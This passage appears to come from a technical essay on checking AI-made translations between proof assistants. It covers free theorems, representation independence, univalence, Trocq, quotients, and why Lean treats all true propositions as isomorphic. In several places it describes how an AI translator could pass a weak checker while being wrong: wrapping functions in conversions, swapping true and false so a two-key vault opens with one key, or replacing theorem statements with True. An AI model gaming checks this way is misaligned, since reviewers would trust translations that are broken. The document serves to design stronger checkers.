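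Free theorems can also greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Teaching notes from the University of Toronto discuss a function f that takes a value of any type and returns a list of values of that type. Suppose that f, given the empty tuple (), returns [(), (), ()]. Then f(4) must be [4, 4, 4]. To prove this, let R be the relation that relates () to 4 and nothing else. The two output lists are related, so they have the same length, and every element of the second is 4. One test therefore determines what f does at every type, while the summing function needed a test for each of its 4.3 billion inputs.

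### A queue stored in two ways

A program that uses hidden data behaves like a polymorphic function, because it has to work whatever type the module uses internally. Angiuli, Cavallo and colleagues (2021), in *Internalizing Representation Independence with Univalence*, use a queue as their example. The interface has a hidden type Q and three operations:

- **empty** is a queue with nothing in it.
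- **enqueue** takes an item and a queue, and returns the queue with the item added.
- **dequeue** takes a queue and returns either nothing or the oldest item together with the remaining queue.

For items of type A, a client that uses a queue to compute a Boolean has the type ∀Q. (Q × (A → Q → Q) × (Q → Maybe (Q × A))) → Bool, where Maybe allows for the answer "nothing". Mitchell and Plotkin (1988) gave the module itself an existential type, meaning that some type Q exists with these operations. By the abstraction theorem, if R is a relation between two implementations' types and each operation in one is related to the corresponding operation in the other, the client returns the same Boolean with either. This property, called representation independence, makes the two implementations contextually equivalent.

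The simplest implementation of a queue keeps one list. New items go on the front and old ones leave from the back, so removing an item means walking through the whole list. A faster one keeps a pair of lists, (front, back), with the back stored in reverse so that the next item to leave comes first. Items enter at the head of the front list and leave from the head of the back list. When the back list is empty, the module reverses the front list and uses it as the new back list. Reversals are slow but rare, so the average time per operation does not grow with the length of the queue.

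A single list L is related to a pair (front, back) when L equals front followed by back reversed. So [1, 2, 3] is related to both ([1], [3, 2]) and ([1, 2], [3]), and queue operations can produce either pair. Adding 3, 2 and 1 to an empty queue produces ([1, 2], [3]). Adding 9, 3 and 2, removing the 9 and then adding 1 produces ([1], [3, 2]).

Each operation has to respect this relation:

- **empty:** [] matches ([], []), because both halves are empty.
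- **enqueue:** One version puts x at the head of L and the other puts x at the head of front, so the results match. If the module then moves everything to the back list, the combined list stays the same.
- **dequeue:** If back starts with x, then L ends with x. Both versions return x, and what remains matches. If back is empty, the pair version returns nothing, but the single-list version returns nothing only if L is empty too.

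The last case fails because the definition above also matches [1, 2, 3] with ([1, 2, 3], []). On these two queues, one version of dequeue returns 3 and the other returns nothing. The module never reaches this state, since it refills the back list as soon as that list runs out, but the relation still has to exclude it, so it needs the further condition that back may be empty only if front is also empty. All three operations then pass, because enqueue and dequeue both end by refilling the back list if necessary.

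Course slides from the University of Washington teach a similar check for ordinary data types. The check uses an invariant, such as this condition on the back list, and a function that maps each stored state to the abstract value it represents. The reviewer first checks that the constructor establishes the invariant, then checks each method's result, which may require both the invariant and the function.

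An isomorphism between the two types is a pair of functions that undo each other. If the items are numbers, one exists, because we can number all the lists and all the pairs of lists and match them up in order. But no isomorphism respects the operations. Suppose h turns pairs into lists and respects dequeue. Repeated removals from ([1], [3, 2]) give 3, 2, 1 and then nothing, and so do repeated removals from ([1, 2], [3]). The only list that behaves this way is [1, 2, 3], so h must send both pairs to it and therefore has no inverse. Yet the two implementations behave the same for every client of the interface. Angiuli and colleagues recover an isomorphism by treating all pairs that match the same list as one value.

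Sometimes there isn't a natural function in either direction. Their other example is the multiset, a collection in which repeats count but order does not. One implementation stores a multiset as a plain list, such as [a, b, a], and the other stores each item with its count, as in [(a, 2), (b, 1)]. The lists [a, b, a] and [b, a, a] both match [(a, 2), (b, 1)] and [(b, 1), (a, 2)]. *Logical relations and parametricity* mentions that Reynolds wanted relations to replace structure-preserving functions partly because relations also work for functions that take functions as arguments.

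### Who chooses the relation

The person or AI system proving the equivalence chooses the relation. *Revisiting Parametricity* (Anand and Morrisett, 2017) states that in Reynolds's original approach, any relation will do as long as each item in the interface respects it. A reviewer doesn't need to approve the choice, because the abstraction theorem covers every relation. Even a strange relation guarantees that clients get the same results if every item in the interface respects it.

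A reviewer needs to approve the interface because it determines which clients the guarantee covers. If the translator could write the interface itself, it could leave out any operation it had translated incorrectly. Theorem Labs divides the work similarly. A program derives the theorem from the source, and the AI system supplies only the translation and the proof.

The relation must include the pairs that the operations create. **empty** requires [] and ([], []) to match, and **enqueue** then requires further pairs to match. The relation must also exclude any pair for which an operation that inspects values returns different visible results. For a simple interface like the queue's, the smallest candidate relates two queues if the same sequence of operations produces them. Every acceptable relation contains that one, so if an inspection gives different results for one of its pairs, no other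 relation will work.

The empty relation, which matches nothing with anything, shows why the interface needs **empty**. Both **enqueue** and **dequeue** respect this relation trivially, because there are no related queues to check them on. But **empty** does not, because it requires at least one match. Without **empty**, the relation would pass for any two implementations, even if one's **dequeue** always returned 7.

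The all-accepting relation matches every queue in one representation with every queue in the other. **empty** and **enqueue** pass, since any two queues they produce are related. **dequeue** fails because the relation matches [] with ([], [3]), and dequeuing returns nothing from the first but 3 from the second. Without **dequeue**, the relation would pass even for a target that threw away every item.

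The abstraction theorem is still true in these cases. A client that can never obtain a queue, or can never inspect one, cannot tell the implementations apart. But programs often have other ways to obtain and inspect queues. For example, another module may supply a queue, or a logging function may print its contents.

An interface can have one operation of each kind and still check very little. With only **empty** and **dequeue**, a relation containing the single pair [] and ([], []) passes, even though it includes no queue with an item in it. With **empty**, **enqueue** and a test for whether a queue is empty, the target could lose every item and store only a Boolean that records whether an item has been added. In the multiset example, the inspecting operation is **count**, which returns how often an item occurs. Related collections must therefore have the same counts, and without **count**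 nothing would distinguish one multiset from another.

Reynolds's fable has a gap of this kind too, because none of the operations it lists returns the imaginary part of a number. A third professor could define i as (0, −1) and otherwise copy Descartes. The relation that matches (x, y) with (x, −y) respects every listed operation, so no one using only those operations could tell the two definitions apart. But a program that plotted this professor's numbers by reading the second component would draw them reflected across the real axis.

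### A check for reviewers

A reviewer can test an interface before any translation exists, because these steps need only the source:

1. List every way in which the rest of the program touches the data. Include equality tests, printing, saving to a file and direct access to fields, even if the module's official interface omits them.
2. For each hidden type, find an operation that creates a value from ordinary data. If there is none, the empty relation will pass. Find out where the values come from and add that operation.
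3. For each hidden type, find operations that give different visible answers for two values that a client can create. If there are none, the all-accepting relation will pass.
4. For each difference that matters to users, write a short client that creates two values with that difference and returns different answers for them. If this is impossible, the interface is too weak to protect that difference.

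For the queue, one such client adds 1 and then 2, removes an item and reports whether it was 1. The result is true for a queue and false for a stack, which removes the newest item first. No relation can make a stack pass as a translation of the queue if the interface allows this client.

If the interface passes, the prover can choose the relation and the machine can check the proof. The fourth step is the hardest to automate because someone has to know which differences matter.

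### When hidden types are not really hidden

The guarantee depends on the language preventing clients from bypassing the interface. *Internal and Observational Parametricity for Cubical Agda* (Van Muylder, Nuyts and Devriese, 2024) notes that free theorems hold in languages where polymorphic programs cannot inspect their type arguments. For example, *Univalent Relational Parametricity* (Lamiaux, 2022) shows by parametricity that a function of type ∀X. X → X can only return its argument. If the function could test whether X is Bool, it could negate Booleans and return everything else unchanged. Java and Python programs can inspect a value's class at run time, so a client could check which kind of queue it has. *Non-Parametric Parametricity* (Neis, Dreyer and Rossberg) restores representation independence in a language with type inspection by generating a new name for the hidden type at run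 time. Inspecting the type then reveals only the new name, and the proof can attach any relation to that name.

Built-in equality causes a similar problem. Wadler applies parametricity to an equality test that works at every type. If the theorem held for such a test, x = y would be true exactly when a(x) = a(y), for every function a. This fails when a sends two different values to the same one, so the pure polymorphic language cannot define the test, and adding it breaks the parametricity theorem. OCaml's built-in equality compares the stored form of values, even when their type is hidden. A client can therefore distinguish ([1], [3, 2]) from ([1, 2], [3]), although both represent the same queue. Haskell avoids this by letting a client compare hidden values only if their type comes with an equality test, much as Bessel supplied one for angles.

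Free theorems hold in a weaker form when a language allows unbounded recursion. Suppose r ignores its input and returns a list whose one element is a computation that never finishes, and a ignores its argument and returns 5. In a language that evaluates elements only when needed, map a (r xs) is [5], but the element of r (map a xs) never finishes. Wadler rules this case out by requiring that a never finish when its argument never finishes.

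C offers much less protection, since client code can read a structure's fields directly through a pointer. Stronger typing does not automatically solve this. *Existential Types for Imperative Languages* shows that even in a strongly typed C-like language, hidden types can break type safety if a program can change a value through one name while using it through another. The reviewer's check of a C module therefore starts with searching the surrounding code for direct access to the module's data.

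In proof assistants, some axioms of classical logic have the same effect as type inspection. A strong form of excluded middle lets a program branch on whether any proposition is true, including "X is Bool". Anand and Morrisett cite a proof that this axiom is not parametric. Lean's standard axioms allow such branching, but Lean can list the axioms a definition depends on, so a checker can flag the affected definitions.

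Van Muylder and colleagues explain that type theory without extra axioms cannot prove a free theorem for all programs of a given type at once. An automatic translation can still generate the theorem and its proof for each particular program. This is usually enough for a translation checker, because it is checking a particular program.

Propositions also need special care. In the earlier translation for Rocq that Anand and Morrisett set out to improve, two propositions count as related if there is any relation between their proofs. This makes `True` and `False` related, so an operation that returns a proposition instead of a Boolean does not count as an inspection. Anand and Morrisett's stronger version requires related propositions to imply each other, but it may also require the relation between the data types to be one-to-one if the propositions mention equality, and to cover every value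 if they begin with "for all".

The queue relation fails both requirements. It matches one list with several pairs, and it leaves out pairs such as ([2], []), which the module never produces. The two implementations are therefore not interchangeable in every theorem about the types themselves, although they are in every program that keeps to the interface. For example, it is true of single lists, but not of pairs, that whenever **dequeue** returns nothing, the next item added will be the next to leave. **dequeue** returns nothing for ([2], []), but if a client then adds 1, the next item to leave is 2.

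## Types: isomorphism, univalence and what they leave open

A translation between proof assistants consists largely of theorems about the types themselves. Checking these theorems requires a criterion for when two types match, as well as a check that the translation respects an interface.

### Two copies of one type

Suppose two files each declare a type with two elements, named true₁ and false₁ in one file and true₂ and false₂ in the other. In type theory, each declaration creates a new type, so the two types are not definitionally equal, and a function that accepts true₁ will reject true₂.

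The types are not provably equal either, although ordinary type theory cannot prove them different. A program can examine a type only through its elements, and here the elements correspond one to one. In *The Marriage of Univalence and Parametricity*, Tabareau, Tanter and Sozeau mention a model of type theory that attaches a Boolean tag to every type. Two types with the same elements can carry different tags, which makes them unequal in this model even though no program can read the tags.

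The usual solution is to require an isomorphism instead, which consists of functions f from A to B and g from B to A such that g(f(a)) = a for every a in A and f(g(b)) = b for every b in B. For the two copies, f sends true₁ to true₂ and false₁ to false₂, and g does the reverse.

An equivalence, written A ≃ B, is an isomorphism with a further condition on its proofs. For each a, applying f to both sides of the proof that g(f(a)) = a gives a proof that f(g(f(a))) = f(a). This must be the same proof as the one obtained by setting b = f(a) in the proof that f(g(b)) = b. The condition ensures that "f is an equivalence" has at most one proof. Every isomorphism can be made into an equivalence, and for ordinary data such as numbers and lists the difference doesn't matter. It matters for the axiom in the next part, which would be inconsistent if it were stated with isomorphisms instead, as Angiuli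 and colleagues point out.

### Univalence and transport

Equal types are equivalent, since the identity function is an equivalence. This gives a map from proofs of A = B to equivalences A ≃ B. Voevodsky's univalence axiom states that this map is an equivalence, so every equivalence between two types comes from exactly one equality.

Under univalence, equivalent types are equal, and equal things have the same properties. So if A ≃ B and P is any construction on types, anything of type P(A) yields something of type P(B), and carrying it over is called transport. Transporting a single element of A applies the equivalence to it.

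The standard example is two versions of the natural numbers in Rocq's library. In the unary version, a number is either 0 or the successor S of another number, so 5 is S(S(S(S(S 0)))). In the binary version, 5 is 101. Unary numbers are good for proofs by induction, and the proof that addition commutes is short. Proofs about binary addition are much longer because they have to handle carries.

But unary numbers are impractical for computing with large numbers. Tabareau and colleagues try to prove by calculation that 12n + 51n⁴ − n⁵ is at least 1,000 when n is 50. The value is 6,250,600, but to compute it Rocq has to build 51 × 50⁴ = 318,750,000 in unary, and it runs out of memory. After a transfer to binary numbers, Rocq completes the proof by calculation.

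Let u convert binary numbers to unary and b convert them back. These functions undo each other, so the types are equivalent. Transport turns unary addition into a function on binary numbers that takes x and y to b(u(x) + u(y)). This function is correct but useless in practice, because it still adds in unary. An AI translator could wrap any source function in conversions like these, and the result would pass a test of equivalence.

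To use the efficient binary addition, written ⊕ here, somebody has to prove one more fact:

b(n + m) = b(n) ⊕ b(m) for all unary n and m.

The equivalence between the types does not imply this, because it doesn't mention ⊕. With this fact, the proof that ⊕ commutes takes four steps:

1. u(x) + u(y) = u(y) + u(x), because unary addition commutes.
2. b(u(x) + u(y)) = b(u(y) + u(x)), by applying b to both sides.
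3. b(u(x)) ⊕ b(u(y)) = b(u(y)) ⊕ b(u(x)), by the fact above.
4. x ⊕ y = y ⊕ x, because b undoes u.

### What bare isomorphism leaves open

An isomorphism that ignores the operations shows very little. The natural numbers are isomorphic to the finite strings of the letters a and b. Listing the strings by length and then alphabetically pairs 0 with the empty string, 1 with a, 2 with b, 3 with aa and 4 with ab. Under this pairing, addition doesn't correspond to joining strings, since 1 + 2 is 3 but joining a and b gives ab, which is paired with 4. A checker that required only an isomorphism between types would let a translator replace numbers with strings.

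A translation can also have the right type and the wrong correspondence. The Booleans have two isomorphisms to themselves, one that leaves both values alone and one that swaps them. Suppose a translator applies the swap everywhere. It turns true into false, false into true, "and" into "or", and "or" into "and", and it exchanges the two branches of every conditional. By De Morgan's law, "not (x and y)" equals "(not x) or (not y)", so the translated operations match the originals under the swap. The theorem "true and x equals x" becomes "false or x equals x", which is also true. No theorem about Booleans inside the translated library would reveal the problem.

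Now suppose the source controls a vault that should open only when two people have both turned their keys. The source returns "key 1 and key 2", and the target returns "key 1 or key 2". The translation is internally consistent, because it uses false to mean both "turned" and "open". But the untranslated sensors and lock still use true for both, so one key is enough to open the vault.

The same swap explains why Lean cannot adopt univalence. With univalence, the two isomorphisms give two proofs that Bool = Bool. Transporting true along one gives true, and along the other gives false, so the proofs must differ. But Lean treats an equality as a proposition and has proof irrelevance, the rule that any two proofs of the same proposition are equal, so adding univalence would imply that true = false.

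### Types together with their operations

The remedy for the strings is to compare each type together with its operations. A type with operations is called a structure, and a structured equivalence is an equivalence between two types that respects every operation. Angiuli and colleagues define "respects" by clauses much like those of a logical relation:

- If the structure picks out an element, the equivalence must send the source's element to the target's.
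- If it contains a function, related inputs must give related outputs.
- If it contains a value of a fixed type, which is the same on both sides, the two values must be equal.

The structure identity principle, a consequence of univalence, states that equality between two structures is equivalent to a structured equivalence between them. So if two structures have a structured equivalence between them, every theorem about one holds for the other. Laws such as associativity need no separate comparison. For unary and binary numbers with zero and addition, it is enough to check that b sends zero to zero and respects addition. The laws then carry over without induction on binary numbers.

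This rules out the strings, because addition commutes and joining strings does not, so no equivalence can carry one operation to the other. But it does not rule out the swapped Booleans, because "and" on one side still matches "or" on the other. Adding the constant true to the structure doesn't help if the translator may also choose what true becomes, since true with "and" matches false with "or".

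The clause for fixed types does help if we add an operation that takes a Boolean to one of two lock actions, "open" or "stay shut", and keep the lock's behaviour fixed. In the source, true opens the lock. For the swap of true and false to respect this operation, false would have to open the lock in the target, but the real lock doesn't work like that. This leaves only the isomorphism that maps each value to itself, and under it "and" does not match "or".

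The designer of a checker therefore has to specify in advance, for every type that passes between translated and untranslated code, which target value stands for which source value. Two different languages share no types, so somebody has to state even that Rocq's true corresponds to Lean's true. The translator in *Aligning HOL-Light and Rocq libraries formally* relies on about 8,000 lines of Rocq proofs that match HOL-Light's numbers, lists and other types with Rocq's own. These proofs also matter for translated types that have no counterpart in Rocq, because theorems about those types mention numbers and lists too.

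### Univalent parametricity

Writing out the four steps for every theorem in a library would take far too long. Tabareau and colleagues' univalent parametricity automates them. It starts from Reynolds's relational interpretation of types, adapted to proof assistants. This raw translation turns every type A into a relation ⟦A⟧, and every term t of type A into a proof that t is related to its counterpart t′. As usual, two functions are related when they take related inputs to related outputs.

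Type theory also needs a clause for the universe, Type, whose elements are themselves types. In the raw translation, any relation between A and B will do:

⟦Type⟧ A B = A → B → Type

This is too permissive for moving theorems around. The empty relation satisfies it for unary and binary numbers, but provides no way to get from one to the other. Univalent parametricity asks for three things instead:

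- a relation R between A and B
- an equivalence e between A and B
- for all a and b, an equivalence between R a b and the equation a = ↑b, where ↑b is b carried back to A along e.

The last item, the coherence condition, requires R to relate exactly those elements that e matches. For the two kinds of number, it excludes both the empty relation and the relation that holds between every pair.

Simpler clauses don't work. A clause that asked only for an equivalence would fail because the universe is an element of a larger universe, so the translation of Type has to satisfy the clause too. That translation is a relation between types, but the clause would require an equivalence. A clause that asked for both a relation and an equivalence without connecting them would also fail. It would allow the relation that matches true with true and false with false to be paired with the equivalence that swaps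 true and false. The method would then relate true to true but transport it to false, and the translation would break down on statements that contain equations.

With all three items, the abstraction theorem holds:

If Γ ⊢ t : A, then ⟦Γ⟧ ⊢ᵤ [t] : ⟦A⟧ t t′.

Here Γ lists the variables in t with their types, [t] is the proof that the method generates, and the u means that this proof may use univalence. The argument is the usual induction, with new work in the cases for types. The case for the universe needs a proof that ⟦Type⟧ A B is equivalent to A = B, which requires univalence. The case for function types needs the principle that two functions are equal if they agree on every argument, which follows from univalence.

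So far, the theorem relates each term only to a copy of itself. Users add other correspondences as entries in a table, each with a source constant, a target constant and a proof that they are related. One entry might contain the unary numbers, the binary numbers and the equivalence between them. Another might contain +, ⊕ and a proof that if n = u(x) and m = u(y), then n + m = u(x ⊕ y). Given a statement about unary numbers, the method replaces each constant that has an entry with its target and proves that the old and new statements are equivalent.

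It can then move a proof of the old statement as a whole. This solves a problem with the raw translation, which has to translate proofs piece by piece. For example, the usual proof that 0 is not a successor relies on how Rocq computes with unary numbers, so its piece-by-piece translation to binary numbers is not well typed.

For programs, users can choose how much work to put in. If the table has no entry for multiplication, the translated squaring function converts its input to unary, multiplies, and converts the result back. If the table has an entry, the function multiplies directly in binary.

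A reviewer of such a translation has to look at the table, because every equivalence derived from it can be correct even when it swaps the Booleans. The swapped Booleans satisfy the universe clause, and De Morgan's law provides a valid entry that relates "and" to "or". The reviewer should therefore set the entries for types at the boundary and can let the translator propose the others. Statements need separate attention. If any two proofs of a proposition count as equal, the clause only requires P and Q to imply each other, so all true statements match.

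### Asking for less than an equivalence

Some proofs need less than an equivalence. Cohen, Crance and Mahboubi (2023), in *Trocq*, consider induction on binary numbers: if a property holds for zero and passes from each number to its successor, it holds for every number. This follows from induction on unary numbers, using only that converting a binary number to unary and back returns the original, and that the conversion to binary respects zero and successor. The automatic methods before Trocq nevertheless used univalence in the proof.

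In other cases there is no equivalence. An infinite sum of nonnegative real numbers may diverge, so rearranging terms under the sum requires a proof of convergence at each step. Mathematicians often add ∞ as a possible value, prove their theorem for all sequences, and then restrict it to the convergent ones. The obvious inclusion of the original numbers into the extended ones misses ∞, so it is not an equivalence, and methods based on equivalence do not cover this transfer.

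Trocq, a plugin for Rocq, splits equivalence into levels. Given a relation R between A and B, these are the levels for the direction from A to B:

| Level | What it provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A function m from A to B |
| 2a | m, and a proof that if m(a) = b, then R relates a to b |
| 2b | m, and a proof that if R relates a to b, then m(a) = b |
| 3 | m, with both of these proofs |
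| 4 | The same as level 3, with a condition on how the two proofs fit together |

Each relation has one level for each direction. Level (0, 0) is an arbitrary relation, as in the raw translation; level (3, 3) is an isomorphism; and level (4, 4) is an equivalence.

Trocq works out which levels a statement needs from how the statement is built. For example, to turn a function from A to B into one from A′ to B′, the new function converts its argument from A′ to A, applies the old function and converts the result from B to B′. Level 1 is enough for both conversions. Turning "P(x) for every x in A" into "P′(x′) for every x′ in A′" also involves converting each x′ to some x, but P(x) helps only if x is related to x′, so the conversion from A′ to A needs level 2a.

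A proof needs univalence only if it must relate the universe to itself at level 2b or higher in at least one direction. Binary induction needs only level (2a, 3) for the relation between the two kinds of number, and Trocq proves it without the axiom.

A weaker relation can still transfer theorems, as with the integers and their remainders on division by 7. Every remainder is also an integer, and its remainder is the same number. Going from an integer to its remainder and back can lose information, because 12 becomes 5. But the remainder of a product depends only on the remainders of its factors: 12 and 10 have remainders 5 and 3, and both 12 × 10 and 5 × 3 have remainder 1. Trocq can therefore derive a theorem about integers from one about remainders, provided that the integer theorem uses equality up to multiples of 7.

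The user has to register the operations a transfer needs at high enough levels, and the transfer can fail if a version is missing. For example, a rule for lists that requires an equivalence between the element types cannot be used to move from lists of remainders to lists of integers. *Trocq parametricity translations for inductives* (2026) describes an extension that generates these rules automatically for many data types.

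Another way to avoid the axiom is to rewrite the proofs. *Proof Repair across Type Equivalences* (Ringer, Porter and colleagues, 2021) transforms an old proof into one that no longer mentions the old type and uses no axioms beyond Rocq's own. The method still requires an equivalence between the types.

### Restoring an equivalence with quotients

The multisets in the previous section have no natural isomorphism, because several lists match several lists of counts. Angiuli and colleagues solve this by changing both types. A quotient of a type treats certain different elements as equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same fraction. Their method works for a relation R with two properties:

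- Every element on each side matches at least one element on the other.
- If x matches y, x′ matches y, and x′ matches y′, then x matches y′.

They call this a quasi-equivalence relation. Two source elements count as equal if R relates them to a common target element, and two target elements count as equal if R relates them to a common source element. The resulting quotients are equivalent, and the class of x corresponds to the class of y exactly when R relates x to y. If the operations respect R, they are also well defined on the quotients, and the structure identity principle applies.

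For multisets, R relates a list to a list of counts if every item occurs equally often in both. Order no longer matters in the quotient, so [a, b, a] and [b, a, a] are the same value. Theorems about one representation can now be transported to the other. For example, union is associative for plain lists because it concatenates them, and transport gives the same law for lists of counts, where a direct proof would have to deal with merging the counts.

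The all-accepting relation is also a quasi-equivalence between any two types that have elements. Each quotient then has only one value, so the quotients are equivalent regardless of what the original types were. As before, only an operation with a visible result rules this out.

One condition on R requires every element to have a match. The queue relation from the previous section doesn't meet it, because it leaves out pairs such as ([2], []). Angiuli and colleagues relate every pair to a list, so they need versions of **enqueue** and **dequeue** that also work on those pairs. The other condition excludes approximate matches. Suppose two measurements match if they differ by at most 0.5. Then 1.0 matches 1.4, 1.8 matches 1.4, and 1.8 matches 2.2, but 1.0 does not match 2.2. The method also fails for some operations that take functions on the hidden type as arguments, because a function on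 the quotient does not determine a function on the original elements.

Kappelmann (2023), in *Transport via Partial Galois Connections and Equivalences (Extended Version)*, objects to this kind of detour. A function that finds the largest number in a list gives the same result for all lists with the same elements, so it should also be usable on sets. But infinite sets match no list. Defining a new type of finite sets first would avoid this problem, but Kappelmann finds this unsatisfactory because it adds unwanted types, and the rest of the argument is the same without them.

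Kappelmann's alternative uses two conversion functions, l and r, and an ordering on each side. It requires x to be below r(l(x)) and l(r(y)) to be below y, so a round trip need not return to its starting point. These conditions need to hold only for elements that the relations cover. The framework also lets the relation for one argument depend on another. This is necessary for subtraction, because integer and natural-number subtraction match only if the second number is no larger than the first. For example, 3 − 5 is −2 for integers, but there is no such natural number.

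### Equivalence as the standard

The strongest reason for a checker to require equivalence is that it protects uses nobody has thought of yet. If two structures are equivalent and the boundary is fixed, any future theorem about one will have a counterpart for the other. A weaker relation supports only some transfers. For example, remainders modulo 7 can show that two integers are different, but not that they are equal. Trocq, a tool for proving theorems, can use such a relation because it replaces a goal with a new one and proves that the new goal implies the old. But a checker that accepted the same relation as a match would let a translator replace the integers with the numbers from 0 to 6.

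The largest effort covered here used the strict standard. In *Autotranslation of Logical Foundations from Rocq to Lean*, Gross (2026) announced that Theorem Labs' Lean translation of the textbook is provably isomorphic to the Rocq original. Gross also described the translation as "non-idiomatic", meaning that it doesn't read like a Lean programmer's code. Isomorphism does not require non-idiomatic code, but a translator that has to prove a match for every type has good reason to stay close to the source.

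For data that a program hides, the arguments favor relations weaker than isomorphism. Requiring an isomorphism would reject the two-list queue, although no client can tell it from the original. A quotient would pass the check, but the program would still run on the unquotiented pairs. Weaker relations are also widely used. Isabelle, another proof assistant, has a package that moves definitions from a type to a quotient of part of that type, and Kappelmann counts more than 2,800 uses of the package in Isabelle's libraries.

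It therefore seems best to require equivalence for types that appear in theorem statements or that other people will build on and, for types that stay hidden, to accept any relation that respects the interface. A hidden type may need equivalence later. If somebody states a theorem about the two-list queue itself, for example, the translator has to restrict the type to pairs that the module can produce, take a quotient, or both.

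## Propositions: why all true statements match, and what can be done

Theorem statements are types too, so a translated theorem can be checked by looking for an isomorphism between source and target. In Lean, this check accepts every pair of true statements.

### Why any two theorems match

Theorem Labs uses the example of 1 = 1 and 2 = 2. Let p be a proof of 1 = 1, and q a proof of 2 = 2.

1. Let f be the function that takes any proof of 1 = 1 and returns q. Let g be the function that takes any proof of 2 = 2 and returns p.
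2. For any proof x of 1 = 1, g(f(x)) is p. Proof irrelevance makes p equal to x, because both prove the same proposition.
3. In the same way, f(g(y)) equals y for any proof y of 2 = 2. So f and g undo each other, and the two statements are isomorphic.
4. Propositional extensionality, which is univalence restricted to propositions, turns the isomorphism into an equality. As propositions, 1 = 1 and 2 = 2 are equal.

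The argument requires only that both statements have proofs. Theorem Labs points out that `True` would pass as a translation of "my C++ compiler is correct" once somebody had proved the compiler correct. Rocq's ordinary propositions don't have proof irrelevance built in, but users can assume it without contradiction. Theorem Labs adds an axiom with this effect to handle statements from Lean.

Defining a more selective relation doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a relation R in Lean is meant to hold between a statement and its faithful translations. R should accept an exact copy, so R(1 = 1, 1 = 1) holds. But the propositions 1 = 1 and 2 = 2 are equal, and equal propositions can replace each other anywhere in Lean, so R(1 = 1, 2 = 2) holds too. The same is true for any other pair of theorems. Even a function that returns the number of symbols in a proposition can't be defined in Lean, because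 it would have to give the same answer for 1 = 1 and Fermat's Last Theorem.

The logician Alonzo Church published a close relative of this argument in 1943, now known as the slingshot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Applications of the Logistic Method* reduces it to three lines, where S is any true sentence:

1. S.
2. The set of all x such that x = x and S is false is the empty set.
3. The empty set is the empty set.

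Lines 1 and 2 are logically equivalent, since the set in line 2 is empty exactly when S is true. Line 3 comes from line 2 by replacing one name of the empty set with another. If neither step changes what a sentence stands for, then every true sentence stands for the same thing as line 3. Church concluded that sentences stand for truth values, so their meaning must be something else. Lean's propositions behave like truth values in this respect, since its standard axioms imply that every proposition equals either `True` or `False`.

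A checker therefore needs information that the proposition itself does not contain. It can look at how the statement is written or how the equivalence is proved. A program outside Lean's logic can read both. For example, it can distinguish "1 = 1" from "2 = 2", which are different expressions even though they denote equal propositions. The rest of this section covers how statements are written.

### Assembling the target from translated parts

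Theorem Labs' remedy is to translate the parts of a statement and require the target to combine them in the same way. It applies to type-level functions, which return types. Suppose F takes two types and returns a third. A checker could accept any type isomorphic to F(A, B) as its translation. Theorem Labs accepts only a type of the form F′(A′, B′), where A ≅ A′, B ≅ B′, and F′ satisfies a condition on all types:

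if C ≅ C′ and D ≅ D′, then F(C, D) ≅ F′(C′, D′).

Here ≅ means "is isomorphic to". The condition has the same form as the function clause of a logical relation, with isomorphic types as the related inputs and outputs.

For example, there are four pairs of Booleans and four functions from Booleans to Booleans, so these two types are isomorphic, and the simple check would let a translator replace pairs with functions. The stronger condition also compares pairs with functions at other types. If A and B have three elements each, there are 9 pairs with one component from each type but 27 functions from A to B, so the translation fails.

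Some functions return data in one use and a type in another. For instance, a conditional can choose between two numbers or between two types. Its translation must return an equal number in the first case and an isomorphic type in the second.

Equality is a type-level function too. It takes two values and returns a proposition. Its translation, eq′, must satisfy this condition:

if a matches a′ and b matches b′, then (a = b) ≅ eq′(a′, b′).

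Suppose a translator makes eq′ return `True` for all inputs. With a = 1 and b = 2, the condition requires an isomorphism between 1 = 2 and `True`. The isomorphism would include a function from proofs of `True` to proofs of 1 = 2, but no such function exists because `True` has a proof and 1 = 2 has none. In general, a translator can write eq′ differently from the source's equality, but it must be true of exactly those pairs whose originals are equal.

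This also separates 1 = 1 from 2 = 2, because the translation of 1 = 1 is eq′(1′, 1′), and 1′ must be the target's number 1.

The remedy works well for most definitions in a library. For example, "n is even" and "this list is sorted" are true for some inputs and false for others, and the translation has to agree with the original on every input.

### Where n + 0 = n slips through

Theorems are harder because they are true of every input. Let P(n) be the proposition n + 0 = n, so the theorem is "for all n, P(n)". If the checker treats P as a single part, the translation P′ of P has to satisfy P(n) ≅ P′(n′) whenever n matches n′.

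Now let P′(n′) be `True` for every n′. For each n, the proposition n + 0 = n has a proof, so it is isomorphic to `True` by the four steps above. The condition therefore holds at every n, even though the translated theorem is "for all n, `True`". Unlike the false translation of equality, which the pair 1 and 2 exposed, this one cannot be caught by checking particular numbers.

The remedy is to divide P further. The theorem is built from "for all", equality, addition and 0, and each of these has its own condition:

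- 0′ must match 0.
- add′(n′, m′) must match n + m whenever n′ matches n and m′ matches m. This fixes the result of add′ for every pair of numbers.
- eq′ must be true exactly where the source's equality is true.
- all′, the translation of "for all", must be true of a translated predicate exactly when the source's predicate holds for every number. It cannot always return `True`, because "n = 0" does not hold for every n.

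The target must then be the statement that all′ forms from eq′(add′(n′, 0′), n′), so a translator can no longer replace the equation with `True`.

We can also see why this works by letting the meaning of + vary. Let S(f) be the statement "for all n, f(n, 0) = n". It is true when f is addition and false when f is multiplication, since 1 × 0 is 0. A target that is always `True` matches S at addition but not at multiplication, so it fails when the condition must hold for every f. Varying addition is not enough for some theorems, such as "x + y = x + y", which is true whatever + means. A checker can distinguish that theorem from `True` only by varying equality as well.

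"For all n, `True`" and the properly assembled statement are still equal propositions in Lean, because both are true. So the checker has to enforce the assembly separately, by inspecting the target's expression or generating the required form from the source.

Under this rule, translators may still define add′ by recursion on a different argument, or let it swap its two inputs, provided they prove it matches addition. If add′ swaps its inputs, unfolding its definition turns x + y = z into y + x = z. The translator has to use the same add′ everywhere, so the swap applies in every theorem that uses addition.

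The rule also depends on what counts as a part. Suppose the source names a long proposition `compiler_correct` and then states a theorem that consists of this name alone. If the checker treats the name as a part, it only requires the two propositions to be isomorphic, and `True` passes again. The same can happen with a named predicate that is true of every input. So the checker has to expand the definitions of propositions and compare their parts.

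### When related propositions agree

The conditions for equality and "for all" can be met when the underlying types are related by an isomorphism, but may be impossible to meet under a weaker relation, such as the one between the two queues. Anand and Morrisett work out when related propositions must have the same truth value.

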